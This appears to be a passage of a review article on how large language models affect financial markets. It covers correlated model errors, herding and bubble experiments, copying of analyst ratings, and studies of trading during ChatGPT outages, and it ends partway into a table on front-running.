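Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven LLMs score 1,946 earnings calls from 2024 on 13 measures, such as sentiment, clarity and political risk. The rank correlation between two models averaged only 0.52. For a call in which the electronics retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs, OpenAI's model scored political risk at 0.75 and Alibaba's scored it at zero, although both mentioned the tariffs in their explanations. But calls the models disagreed about were not followed by more trading, wider bid-ask spreads, more volatile returns or more disagreement among analysts.

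The two studies measure different things, which may explain the conflict. Boustanifar and Mansouri average disagreement over all 13 measures, many of which matter little to a share price in the days after a call. On sentiment, the measure closest to a trading signal, the correlation between models was 0.85. Cheng and colleagues also used old models, whose training data ends before November 2023, and Boustanifar and Mansouri found that newer models disagree less.

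Other tests also found differences between models. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), models that received identical news and market data made widely different forecasts, and two versions of Llama 4 differed more than almost any other pair. In *PriceSeer* (2026), three of the six models spread money across many industries, while the other three shared a different investment style.

None of this rules out shared errors. If three models rate a headline at 60, 65 and 75 and the right rating is 40, their ratings differ but are all too high. In the formula, each model's variance σ² consists of a shared part, ρσ², and a part that differs between models, (1 − ρ)σ². With the figures from Ross and colleagues, these are 0.010 and 0.011. Cheng and colleagues measure only the second part, the distance between the models, and a study could find large distances even if the shared part were just as large.

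### Whether private data, prompts and mandates restore diversity

Most of these experiments gave every model the same text and instructions, but real funds write their own prompts, buy their own data and follow different investment rules.

Prompts seem to affect how similarly models behave. In a simulated market that Ren and colleagues describe, agents with similar prompts behaved alike. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, and the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Mixing two model families lowered it to 0.40. But even at 0.40, the formula implies that any number of models is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent ones (1/0.40).

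Chong and colleagues gave each agent a private random number that it could use to vary its choice. This reduced the correlation between Pro agents in two of three settings, but it did not restore their advantage, and the lone Pro agent lost its advantage. Making some decisions at random makes an investor less like other investors but no better informed.

Private research should help more, because it brings in new information along with independent errors. Suppose each fund gives half the weight to an LLM's estimate and half to its own research, and the funds' research errors are unrelated. The variance of the shared error is proportional to the square of the LLM's weight, so the floor falls from 0.010 to 0.0025 and the typical shared error halves. None of these experiments tested this. The benefit would also be smaller if the funds used the same LLM to interpret their private data, because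 a model that overrates share buybacks in headlines will also overrate them in confidential reports.

Funds with different mandates act differently on the same opinion. *TrustTrade* (2026) found that agents built on one small model, GPT-4o-mini, earned higher returns but had larger losses along the way when they had to invest all their money than when they could hold some back. In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, much of the similarity between agents from different model families arose because they started with identical portfolios and so ran out of cash or shares at about the same time. Funds with different holdings and limits would avoid some of that similarity. But different mandates do not correct a wrong opinion, and many funds are barred from short selling, so they cannot trade against an overpriced share.

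Funds may be able to use different models without any of them losing accuracy. Research cited in *Monoculture Robust Learning* finds that many tasks have several equally accurate models that give conflicting answers on individual cases. But a fund has little reason to choose a less popular model for the sake of the market, and if one model is clearly the best, every fund has a reason to use it.

Nobody has measured how much correlation remains once real funds have added their own data, prompts and limits. Economists have standard ways to measure how similar traders' positions are, but Ren and colleagues found no study that applied them to LLM agents trading in live markets.

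## Herding: following the market against one's own information

Herding means following the market's trades instead of one's own information. An investor who is herding would make the same trade even if their own information pointed the other way. If five funds read that a company has won a large contract and all buy its shares, none of them is herding, because each would have sold on bad news. Economists call such similar trading on shared news spurious herding. A sixth fund is herding in the strict sense if it has evidence that the contract will lose money but buys because everybody else is buying.

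Trading records show only that six funds bought, so they look the same in both cases. Researchers therefore study herding mostly in experiments, where they know what information each trader had.

### How a cascade starts, and how a moving price stops it

Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and its price stays at 50. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees the earlier trades and receives a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70% of the time.

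1. The first trader gets a good signal, values the asset at 70 and buys.
2. The second also gets a good signal, values it at 84 and buys.
3. The third gets a bad signal. It cancels out one of the two good signals that the purchases revealed, which leaves a value of 70. The third trader buys too.
4. The fourth learns nothing from the third purchase, because the third trader would have bought with either signal. The fourth is therefore in the same position and also buys regardless.

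This is an information cascade. From the third trader on, nobody can learn anything new about the asset from watching trades. Every trader is acting sensibly, but if the first two signals were wrong, everyone keeps buying a worthless asset. With these numbers, about 16% of cascades go the wrong way.

Cascades form easily here because the price never moves. The economists Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky showed in 1998 what changes when it does. In their model, which Hansen and Lee set out in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026), a dealer resets the price after each trade to the asset's expected value, given all the trades so far. The price rises to 70 after the first purchase and 84 after the second. The third trader, whose bad signal implies a value of 70, now sells. In general, if the price is 100q,

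value with a good signal = 100 × 0.7q / [0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)]

value with a bad signal = 100 × 0.3q / [0.3q + 0.7(1 − q)]

The price already reflects whatever earlier trades revealed. A trader with a favorable private signal therefore always values the stock above its price, and one with an unfavorable signal always values it below, so traders do best to follow their own signals.

Herding can still be profitable if traders know something that the dealer doesn't. Suppose the asset is worth 50, but there is a 15% chance that an "information event" has changed its value to 0 or 100. Only traders who receive a signal know that the event has happened, and 95% of traders receive one when it has. The dealer therefore sees only a 14% chance that any given trade comes from an informed trader, and two purchases raise the price to just 58. A third trader with a bad signal knows that both buyers were probably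 informed, so they value the asset at 69 and buy. Dealers in real markets may be similarly unaware that two companies are in merger talks.

### The Federal Reserve experiment

Hansen and Lee, of the US Federal Reserve, used this model to test whether LLMs herd. They repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London and published in 2009. Participants traded in groups of eight over eight rounds, each trading once. In every round, before seeing a signal, they said what they would do if it was good and if it was bad. Their answers showed directly whether they would ignore their own information.

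The LLMs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. In one version of the experiment everyone knew that the event had happened, so herding never paid. In the other the dealer did not know, so it sometimes did. The table averages the four models:

| Decision | Event known: people | Event known: LLMs | Event uncertain: people | Event uncertain: LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
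| Buy on a good signal, sell on a bad one ("rational") | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, don't trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Make the same trade on either signal (cascade trading) | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| – with the majority of earlier trades (herding) | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| – against the majority (contrarian) | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Don't trade on either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
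| Trade against both signals (error) | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

Hansen and Lee estimated the split between herding and contrarian trades among people. The remaining cascade trades came after equal numbers of purchases and sales, so there was no majority to follow.

The LLMs never herded, but mainly because they ignored the other traders' trades. In one round, after four purchases and one sale, the price was 62. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, as if nobody had traded yet. The correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought on either signal. The same mistake explains the contrarian trades, because a model that never values the asset above 70 will sell on any signal once the price exceeds 70.

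The LLMs were therefore less rational than the label "rational" suggests. When the event was uncertain, herding would have been more profitable in 37% of their decisions, but they never herded in those cases. The professionals also failed to herd in most of the cases where it would have been more profitable for them.

Hansen and Lee then told the models in each round whether theory recommended herding. The models herded in 47% of decisions when the event was uncertain, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the experiment's currency. This mostly tests whether LLMs follow instructions, since no real fund knows when herding is optimal. The profit figure is also probably too high, because the formula behind it treats every purchase as new evidence, even when the buyer was herding and revealed nothing.

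Herding that is profitable for traders can leave some markets badly mispriced. Hansen and Lee simulated 1,000 markets in which traders herded whenever theory recommended it. The median pricing error disappeared faster than when everyone followed their own signal, so the typical market became more efficient. But the average error never reached zero, because a few markets got stuck in cascades that had started from wrong signals.

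The original experiment used white for good signals and blue for bad ones. Using green for good and red for bad made little difference to the LLMs. But when red meant good and green meant bad, and the event was uncertain, the share of "rational" decisions fell from 99% to 51%. Claude 3.5 traded against its signals every time, and Llama 3 began to herd. Claude 3.7, the most capable of the four models, behaved much as before.

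### Traders who never herd can still trade alike

In the experiment, each trader's signal is drawn independently, so an error in one trader's signal doesn't make an error in another's more likely. Funds that use an LLM to read the news may not have independent signals. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that if AI also decides whether news is good or bad, traders' signals may become more alike and their trades more correlated.

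If every trader takes the same signal from one model that is right 70% of the time, they are all wrong together 30% of the time. This is a shared error, as in the previous section, and not herding, because each trader follows the signal they have.

Adjusting the price after each trade does not protect the market against errors that traders share. A dealer who believes the signals are independent raises the price to 99 after five purchases in a row, even though all five buyers may have relied on the same mistaken reading. Because different models' errors are strongly correlated, a low rate of herding is weak evidence that LLM traders will behave differently from one another.

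### Bubbles in simulated markets

Other researchers have let LLMs trade an asset with each other and compared its price with its fundamental value, which is what its future payments are worth. Herding can cause a bubble, in which the price rises far above that value, but bubbles can also form without herding.

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 human markets with markets of 20 copies of one LLM, using a classic laboratory design that often produces bubbles among people. In each of 30 periods, traders choose between cash that earns 5% interest and an asset that pays an average dividend of 0.70. At the end, each unit of the asset pays 14, which is its fundamental value throughout (0.70 / 0.05).

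In the human markets, the average price was typically about 21 away from the asset's value of 14. The gap was 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 for GPT-4o and 5.1 for GPT-3.5, the least accurate of the six models. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, GPT-3.5 produced a bubble without a crash, and Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below value before recovering. When all six models traded together, one of three markets had a bubble. The LLMs' strategies also varied less than people's.

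*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes a more realistic market with an order book, in which copies of GPT-4o had different roles, such as market maker, speculator or optimist. The share was worth $28. When trading began at $14, the price rose to about $28. When it began at $56, the price stayed far above $28 for all 15 rounds.

That asymmetry may come from the set-up. Each market had two optimists and no pessimists, and the rules banned short selling. Every trader also started with $1 million in cash but only $280,000 in shares, so there was plenty of money to support a high price.

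The agents also kept to their assigned strategies even when they lost money. A bubble in such a market may therefore result more from the researcher's prompts than from GPT-4o. Lopez-Lira worries that similar prompts given to similar models could produce correlated trades in real markets.

Bubbles were much more common in the experiment by Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*. Six agents forecast a price for 50 periods, and their forecasts determine it:

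price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects 5% interest, so the fundamental value is 60. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 300, the price is about 289, so high forecasts nearly come true.

Five of the six human groups in the original experiment produced bubbles. Of 15 LLMs tested separately, four, including OpenAI's o3, produced bubbles in every run, and a fifth did in 40% of runs. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini stayed at or very near 60. The other seven produced no bubbles but mostly made biased forecasts. Bubbles came mainly from models of middling ability, which could extrapolate a trend but did not work out the fundamental value. One of them, Qwen3-14B, stopped producing bubbles when the researchers turned off its reasoning.

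In a market of six different models, about half of 50 runs had a bubble, although only two of the models produced bubbles on their own. In another market, Gemini 3 Flash joined five copies of Qwen3-14B. It began by forecasting 60, then inferred the other agents' behavior and followed the trend. It earned 38% more than the Qwen agents and made the bubbles sharper. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend, but more cautiously, and it dampened the price swings.

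Gemini's switch comes close to herding in the strict sense, because Gemini dropped its own estimate of the value to follow the market. But its task was to forecast the price, so following the market was the right decision.

### Why the simulations disagree

The four experiments reward traders for different things:

| Experiment | What traders earn | What sets the price | Result for LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
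| Hansen and Lee | The gap between the price and the asset's true value | A dealer who learns from trades | No herding unless prompted, or with reversed colours |
| Henning and colleagues | Dividends, interest and a known final payment | Traders' orders | Mostly close to value |
| Lopez-Lira | Dividends, interest and the last market price | Traders' orders | Low prices corrected, high prices not |
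| Saxena and colleagues | A reward for forecasting the next price | The average forecast | From no bubbles to constant ones |

Whether traders eventually receive the asset's true value probably matters a lot. If they do, a trader who ignores the crowd and is right makes money in the end. In the market of Saxena and colleagues, an agent earns nothing for a period if its forecast is off by more than seven, so one that keeps forecasting 60 while the price is 300 earns nothing.

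GPT-4o's results give this explanation some support. It kept prices close to value in the experiment with a final payment, but not when Lopez-Lira started the price at $56 and promised no such payment. The prompts and trading rules also differed, so this is only suggestive. Ordinary shares have no date on which someone pays their true value, so the stock market is more like the two experiments without a final payment, though no stock market sets prices by averaging forecasts.

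The mix of traders also matters. Most of the reassuring results come from markets made up of copies of one model. Using several models may make shared errors less likely, but in both studies that tried it, some mixed markets had bubbles even though some of the models were stable on their own.

Familiarity could be another reason for the good results. Since the 1980s, economists have written about the market that Henning and colleagues used, so an LLM may recognise the problem and recall the textbook answer. It can't do that with a real company whose value nobody knows.

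### Copying an analyst's rating

Even if LLMs ignore other traders' orders, they may still copy an opinion they are given. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) tested this with 8,868 analyst reports on individual companies. The opening sentence of each report gave a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. Hu and Zhao asked 19 LLMs for their own rating after reading the original report, a version without that sentence, or a version with a false rating.

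GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87% of the time when it could not see the rating and 95% when it could. When the rating was replaced with a false one, GPT-5 gave the false rating in 34% of cases. This is a better test of herding, because the rest of the report still supported the original rating. GPT-5 had disagreed with the analyst only 13% of the time when it saw no rating, so the false rating must have changed its answer in at least 21% of cases. Across all the models, agreement with the false rating ranged from 11% to 60%, and larger models were not reliably more independent.

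This result may differ from the Federal Reserve experiment's because a rating gives an LLM the analyst's conclusion in words, while a list of trades has to be interpreted. If so, LLMs would be more likely to herd on published opinions than on prices. Analysts' opinions also tend to be optimistic. In this sample, 72% of the ratings were bullish and 0.3% bearish, so funds that give an LLM the same reports may all receive the same optimistic advice.

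Hu and Zhao could not show that copying made the models' investment advice worse. When they checked the ratings against later returns, the analysts were right 33% of the time, the same as random guessing among three options. GPT-5 scored 33.0% with the analyst's rating and 33.6% without it. Removing every strongly opinionated sentence raised its score to 34.2%. The study tested one model at a time, with no market in which copied opinions could move a price.

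### Traders without clients or capital

Simulations can show that a mechanism works and how a given model responds when one condition changes. They are much less useful for estimating how often herding will happen in real markets, because the simulated traders have nothing at stake. Hansen and Lee made the currency in their experiment worthless, then worth £1 million a unit, and the LLMs behaved almost the same in both cases.

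A fund manager whose clients withdraw money after a bad quarter has a financial reason to hold what competitors hold, even when a good signal suggests otherwise. If an LLM recommends selling a popular share, the manager may overrule it, and the fund will then herd even though the LLM did not. None of these simulations includes clients who can withdraw their money.

The agents in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) were closer to a real market, trading 12 crypto tokens with real money. They all ran on the same Qwen model but had instructions from different users. The study reports herding and suggests that the shared model, similar prompts and shared view of the market amplified it. By the strict definition, some of this would be spurious herding. Yet 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling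 the same token, so the different instructions seem to have preserved some disagreement. The figure doesn't show how evenly the agents were split, since a period with 95 purchases and five sales would also count.

To separate herding from a common response to news, researchers need to know what each agent saw before it traded. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) records this for agents from four model families in live markets, and uses a natural experiment based on which agents could see which others. If agents trade more alike only when they can see each other, a shared model or headline cannot fully explain the similarity.

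## What happened to trading when ChatGPT went down

The effect of AI is harder to isolate in real markets than in simulated ones, where researchers decide what every trader knows. The companies that people look up on ChatGPT also get more news coverage and attention from private investors, so their shares would trade differently even if the AI had no effect. An outage gets around this problem because it removes the AI for an hour or two while the rest of the market carries on.

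### Why an outage works as an experiment

On Tuesday 31 January 2023, ChatGPT was down from 12:30 to 13:34 New York time. An outage study compares each share's trading in those 64 minutes with its trading at the same time of day when ChatGPT was working, for example on the previous five trading days. Comparing a share with itself removes lasting differences between companies. Using the same time of day removes the daily rhythm of trading, which is busiest after the opening and before the close. In simplified form, researchers estimate

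outcome = β × outage + share effect + time-of-day effect + other controls + noise

The outcome might be trading volume, and "outage" is 1 while ChatGPT is down and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β (beta) is the change in the outcome caused by the outage, provided nothing else differed between the outage and the comparison days.

The studies' results suggest that market panics didn't cause the outages by sending too many investors to ChatGPT, which would have undermined this method. If panics had caused them, trading would have been busier than normal during outages, but the studies found it was quieter. The causes that OpenAI has disclosed also look unrelated to share prices. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, found causes for 11 of 21 outages, including software bugs, database faults and a power failure at a data centre. Demand may be a bigger problem for future studies. ICTbusiness'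 *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that four major AI apps had six days of severe disruption in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the same quarter of 2026, as workloads grew.

Investors can also switch to another model. Few rivals were open to the public in early 2023, so switching probably mattered less then than it does now. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a test by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that is designed to account for switching. The test covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025 and separates severe outages at one provider from outages at several. It then compares how share prices respond to news with and without an outage. If investors switch, losing one provider should change that response less than losing several.

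The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) records a September 2026 outage that affected ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok at the same time. Such outages make it harder to switch to another chatbot, but they are more likely than outages of a single chatbot to have a common cause, such as a fault at a cloud provider, which could also disrupt brokers or news services.

A two-hour outage can't show effects that take months to build up, such as a fund closing its research desk. A drop in trading during the outage may also reflect delayed orders as much as lost ones, since an investor who can't get an answer at noon may place the same order at three. And an outage mainly affects people who type questions into ChatGPT; it wouldn't affect a fund that runs its own copy of an open model.

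### Less trading when ChatGPT was down

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) was the first outage study to appear. It covers eight major outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023. Trading volume fell, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain. Two articles from the researchers' university give different figures, roughly 6% in Alvin Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* and about 10% in Vince Chong's earlier *Generative AI and the stock market*.

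The delay before trading fell suggests that investors were using ChatGPT for research rather than having programs use it to place orders. The outages lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours, and volume fell noticeably only after about 30 minutes. If programs had been using ChatGPT to place orders, trading should have dropped at once, but people using it for research could still act on the answers they already had.

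Volume also fell more for companies with news just before or during the outage, and more among institutions than among private investors. For most of 2023, ChatGPT users generally could not search the web with it, so anyone who wanted help with a new announcement had to paste in the text. The larger drop for companies with news therefore suggests that people were using ChatGPT to read documents they already had.

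Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that price impact and return variance also fell, and their 2024 working paper reported narrower bid-ask spreads. They attribute these changes to a loss of informed trading. When fewer people trade on new information, prices move less, and dealers have less need to protect themselves against better-informed customers.

To study the longer term, the researchers used the outages to measure how much investors in each company used AI. If a company's trading volume fell sharply when ChatGPT was down, many of its investors presumably relied on it. Share prices of companies with more AI-assisted trading by this measure became more informative in the long run. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the outages, because the companies were not chosen at random. Share prices of companies with a lot of news and active institutional investors may have become more informative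 for other reasons.

### Twenty-one outages and 2,340 shares

Xiaoxue He used a longer list of outages, from January 2023 to December 2024, and focused on private investors. The data contain 1.56 million observations, each covering one stock over five minutes.

Stock exchanges don't record who placed an order, so the study uses prices to identify private investors' trades. US brokers usually send private investors' orders to trading firms that fill them away from the exchange, at prices a fraction of a cent better than those quoted. A buyer might pay $100.018 for a share quoted at $100.02. The study counts an off-exchange trade as a private investor's purchase if its price is 0.1 to 0.4 cents below a whole cent, and as a sale if it is 0.1 to 0.4 cents above.

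Barber and co-authors (2024) tested this rule by placing about 85,000 small orders of their own. It identified only 35% of them, and mislabelled purchases as sales, or the reverse, in 28% of those. These labelling errors matter little for total volume but a good deal for any result that depends on whether private investors were buying or selling.

| | Cheng, Lin and Zhao | Xiaoxue He |
|---|---|---|
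| Outages | 8, in February–August 2023 | 21, in 2023–2024 |
| Trading volume | About 6% lower, all investors | 5.6% lower, private investors |
| Price impact | Lower | 15% lower |
| Bid-ask spread | Narrower (2024 draft) | 2.5% narrower as quoted, 4.4% as paid |
| Volatility | Lower | 9.0% lower |
| Interpretation | Less informed trading | Less synchronised noise |

The two studies probably cover many of the same outages, so they don't independently confirm each other. Eleven of the 21 outages in the other study fall in the same seven months as the eight that Cheng, Lin and Zhao studied.

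Xiaoxue He split volatility into a part specific to each company, a part shared by its industry and a part shared by the whole market. During outages the company part fell by 12.1%, the industry part by 20.6% and the market part by 27.5%. Share prices also moved together less. Within an industry, the strongest common pattern explained 14.1% of the variation in five-minute returns during outages, compared with 20.8% at matched times. On this account, ChatGPT gives many private investors similar answers, so mistakes that would normally cancel out push many shares in the same direction at once.

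The 27.5% fall in the market's common movement looks too large for this explanation. Even if private investors accounted for a fifth of all trading, a 5.6% drop in their volume would reduce total trading by only about 1%.

Chance differences between days more likely explain part of it. Market-wide volatility is the same for every share at a given time, so the million-odd observations provide only 21 outages to compare with about 100 normal periods. The outage of 26 December 2024, for example, covered the last two hours of a quiet trading day after Christmas. Its comparison days include 18 December, when the Federal Reserve announced its interest-rate decision at 14:00 and the S&P 500 fell by almost 3%, and Christmas Eve, when the market closed at 13:00. The study checks for major economic announcements on the days of the outages but apparently not on the comparison days.

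Such coincidences can also work the other way, as on 21 February 2023, when the longest outage lasted all day and the S&P 500 fell by 2%. But they don't reliably cancel out over 21 outages, especially as the three longest account for 40% of the total outage time.

In one of several checks, Xiaoxue He treated each outage as if it had happened a day earlier. As expected, these fake outages have no statistically significant effects, but the estimated effect on private investors' trading is still about half the size of the real one. Some of the 5.6% may therefore reflect trading that was already slower than earlier in the comparison week. Another check leaves out the five outages that began before 10:00. The estimated fall in volatility is then slightly larger but no longer significant (a t-statistic of −1.60, compared with −2.18 for the full sample). The falls in company and industry volatility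 remain significant.

### Two explanations for a calmer market

Both studies found that markets were calmer without ChatGPT. Whether that is good or bad depends on what kind of trading disappeared.

Suppose news of a contract makes a $100 share worth $110. When ChatGPT is working, investors read the announcement quickly and push the price to $108 within an hour. During an outage, they push it only to $104 in the same time. The price moves less during the outage, but it ends the hour further from the share's value.

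Now suppose there is no news and the share is worth $100. ChatGPT gives thousands of people the same overly pessimistic answer, and their sales push the price down to $97 before it recovers. During an outage the price stays at $100, so it is again calmer, but this time it is also more accurate.

Lower volatility and narrower spreads fit both cases. In Kyle's model, an outage that removed only random, uninformed trades would raise price impact, contrary to what both studies found. This favours the informed-trading explanation. But the model leaves out the risk dealers take by holding shares. If private investors all sell at once, dealers hold more shares than they want and widen their spreads to compensate. Removing synchronised noise can therefore make a market more liquid.

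Broker outages are a precedent for ChatGPT outages. Eaton and co-authors (2022) studied outages at Robinhood, a commission-free trading app popular with inexperienced investors. During these outages, shares that private investors favoured became more liquid and less volatile. Outages at traditional brokers had the opposite effect. This suggests that the effect of an outage depends more on which kind of investor stops trading than on how many do.

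Robinhood outages are an imperfect comparison because they stop people from trading, whereas people can still trade without ChatGPT's advice when it goes down. Xiaoxue He found signs that they trade differently during ChatGPT outages. Private investors tend to buy shares that have fallen overnight and sell those that have risen, which supplies liquidity to others. This tendency was more than five times as strong during outages, but it appeared only in response to overnight price changes, not those of the previous few days.

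### Tests that can tell the explanations apart

Prices after the trade are more informative than volatility during it. If investors trade on real information, the price should stay where they pushed it or move further in the same direction. If they overreact, it should move back.

Xiaoxue He ran this test separately for sales and purchases. At normal times, prices were slightly lower for about 15 minutes after heavy selling by private investors, and then recovered. If all of their orders in a five-minute interval were sales, the price was on average about 0.2% higher three days later, so they had sold too cheaply. During outages, prices fell by about 0.3% instead. This fits the overreaction explanation, since private investors seem to have sold at better times without ChatGPT.

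The difference is only weakly significant. Its t-statistic is between 1.68 and 1.88 in absolute value at every horizon up to three days, below the usual threshold of about 2, and falls to 1.08 at five days. At five days, the fake outages produced a larger difference than the real ones, with a t-statistic of 1.74.

The results for purchases differ from those for sales. Xiaoxue He reports that outages had no significant effect on the buy side, but the study's detailed estimates include one at three days (t = −2.79), the most significant outage effect in the main return test. After an interval in which private investors only bought, the price fell by about 0.4% over three days if ChatGPT was down during the interval and rose by about 0.2% otherwise. By this measure, people bought better with ChatGPT than without it. The study focuses on sales because people can normally sell only what they already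 own, which may make the decision more deliberate. That is a reason to analyse the two sides separately, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT would improve purchases and worsen sales.

A second test of the explanations is whether private investors trade in the same direction. If ChatGPT makes them act together, their orders should be more one-sided when it is working. Xiaoxue He found no significant difference. The balance between purchases and sales fluctuated 1% to 2% more from one interval to the next during outages, which Xiaoxue He interprets as a sign that ChatGPT coordinates trading. But this balance also varies more when there are fewer trades, just as the share of heads varies more in 50 coin tosses than in 100. The number of trades fell by 6.3%, which would increase the random part of the fluctuation by about 3%. The observed change could therefore arise without any change in how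 investors think.

The evidence on disagreement has a similar weakness. The study infers disagreement from turnover, the fraction of a company's shares that changes hands. One of its measures subtracts market-wide turnover from private investors' turnover in a given stock. This measure rose during outages, but it would also rise if institutions cut their trading more than private investors did, which is what Cheng, Lin and Zhao found.

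Other evidence also suggests that ChatGPT does not give everybody the same view. Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, analysed people's questions to an AI service and its answers. Differences between users explained most of the variation in the answers. Use of the service was associated with more informed trading and lower liquidity, as one would expect if dealers were protecting themselves against better-informed customers.

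Cheng, Hu and Li found a link between disagreement among models and lower returns over the following week, and this link was 67% weaker during ChatGPT outages. This suggests that ChatGPT's answers influence what investors believe, and that different models can lead investors to disagree as well as to agree.

A third test compares companies with and without news. Informed trading should depend on having something to learn, and trading volume fell more for companies with news, which supports that explanation. Xiaoxue He found that the outage effect on returns after sales was weaker for companies with many recent events. That result is statistically stronger than the basic return test, and Xiaoxue He interprets it to mean that ChatGPT gives more varied answers when it has more material.

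These two results are compatible, because ChatGPT may help investors when they have a document to read and mislead them when they don't. Peng and co-authors reached a similar conclusion about AI-written posts, which added information on Seeking Alpha and noise on WallStreetBets. A more decisive study would take companies that report earnings during an outage and track their share prices for several weeks. If ChatGPT helps investors read news faster, those prices should drift more after the announcement than those of similar companies that reported while ChatGPT was working. If it mainly causes overreaction, they should reverse less.

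### A month without ChatGPT, and funds that adopted it

ChatGPT was unavailable for longer in Italy, where the data-protection authority ordered a halt to the service at the end of March 2023. It returned about four weeks later. Even-Tov and co-authors (2025) used the ban to study investors' portfolios. According to Xiaoxue He's summary, the ban increased the correlation across investors' holdings and made their portfolios more volatile, but did not change their risk-adjusted returns.

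If the correlation is between the shares within each portfolio, ChatGPT had been helping people diversify, but that wouldn't show whether it makes investors more alike. A chatbot that recommends the same 20 diversified shares to everyone would reduce each person's risk and still lead them all to make the same trades. The ban also affected only one country's users, so it is better evidence about their behaviour than about market prices.

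Hedge funds are more likely to move prices. *Generative AI and Asset Management*, by Sheng and co-authors, compares funds that adopted generative AI with funds that didn't, before and after ChatGPT's launch. Hedge funds that adopted it earned 2–4% more a year after adjusting for risk (3–5% in another version of the paper). The researchers also used ChatGPT outages to test whether AI caused the higher returns. Other kinds of fund did not gain from adopting AI, and in a 2025 conference version, neither did smaller, younger or less active hedge funds.

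The researchers attribute the gains to the funds' AI specialists and to ChatGPT's ability to analyse information about individual companies. They found that hedge funds' use of AI made prices more efficient but at first widened the gap between what different investors knew. This supports the view that informed trading disappears during outages, at least among professionals. It could also explain why spreads might be wider when ChatGPT is working, even though prices are becoming more accurate.

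Part of the funds' advantage may still come from good management. Funds that hired AI specialists early may have been better at other things too. Comparing each fund with its own past removes only the differences between funds that stay constant over time.

### When more adoption stops helping

The rival explanations could both be right at different levels of adoption. Wang's *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* (2026) models a market in which LLMs add information to investors' orders but also make investors' errors more alike. The added information matters more when few investors use an LLM, but the effect of the shared errors grows as adoption spreads. In the model, market efficiency therefore rises with adoption to a peak and then declines.

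A simple calculation, separate from Wang's model, shows how this can happen. Suppose the price reflects an average of two estimates, one from people who use the same LLM and one from people who rely on older methods. Each group makes a shared error, and the two errors are unrelated. If the LLM group has weight a, the variance of the pricing error is

a² × (LLM error)² + (1 − a)² × (older methods' error)²

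Suppose the LLM's estimates are typically off by $3 and those of the older methods by $4. With no LLM users, the price is typically wrong by $4. The error is smallest, at $2.40, when the LLM group has a weight of 64%, because the mistakes of the LLM and the older methods partly cancel out. If everybody uses the LLM, the error rises to $3.

In this example, full adoption is worse than the peak but better than no adoption, so a decline after the peak doesn't necessarily leave the market worse than it was before AI. If a better model cuts the LLM error to $2, the peak moves and the best weight rises to 80%.

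Wang found that variance ratios rose during ChatGPT outages and interprets the rise as slower price discovery. That follows if the ratios were already at or above 1. If they were below 1, as often happens over short periods, the rise would mean that fewer price moves reversed, which would fit the opposite explanation, that ChatGPT causes overreactions.

Wang then used the outages to measure how strongly each company's shares depended on ChatGPT users. Shares that depended more on them had larger gains in efficiency after ChatGPT's launch, but these gains peaked about 10.5 months later, in mid-October 2023. Private investors' trading profits also improved relative to institutions', although Cheng, Lin and Zhao concluded that ChatGPT increased institutions' information advantage.

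The date of the peak is uncertain because time since launch is only a rough measure of adoption. Rival chatbots became more popular during 2023, so ChatGPT outages may have become a worse measure of AI use just as the gains appeared to fade. Investors could also have started using AI for companies that had been less exposed, which would have narrowed the gap between the two groups even if efficiency was still improving in both.

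The dates also make it harder to reconcile Wang's results with the claim that ChatGPT was mainly adding noise. Fourteen of the 21 outages Xiaoxue He studied happened before mid-October 2023, when, by Wang's estimate, the efficiency gains were still growing. Cheng, quoted in Alvin Lee's article, attributes the gains he found to limited adoption. If nearly everyone relied on one tool, he argues, there would "only be one voice in the market".

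Researchers could test the hump directly by comparing the effects of early and late outages. Losing the AI should make prices less accurate while adoption is below the peak, but losing some of it should make them more accurate once adoption is past the peak. Only six of the 21 outages took place in 2024, too few to look for this reversal. Researchers could also use the more frequent outages of 2026, but they would have to account for investors who switched to another model.

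## Trading ahead of disclosures and other investors' orders

During a ChatGPT outage, investors lose help with documents that anyone can read. Traders can earn more by acting before other people have the document, or before a large investor has finished buying. People call much of this front-running, but the word covers four different acts:

| Act | US law | Effect on the price | Who bears the cost |
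|---|---|---|---|
| A broker buys for itself before filling a client's order | Generally illegal | Rises a little sooner, without new information | The client |
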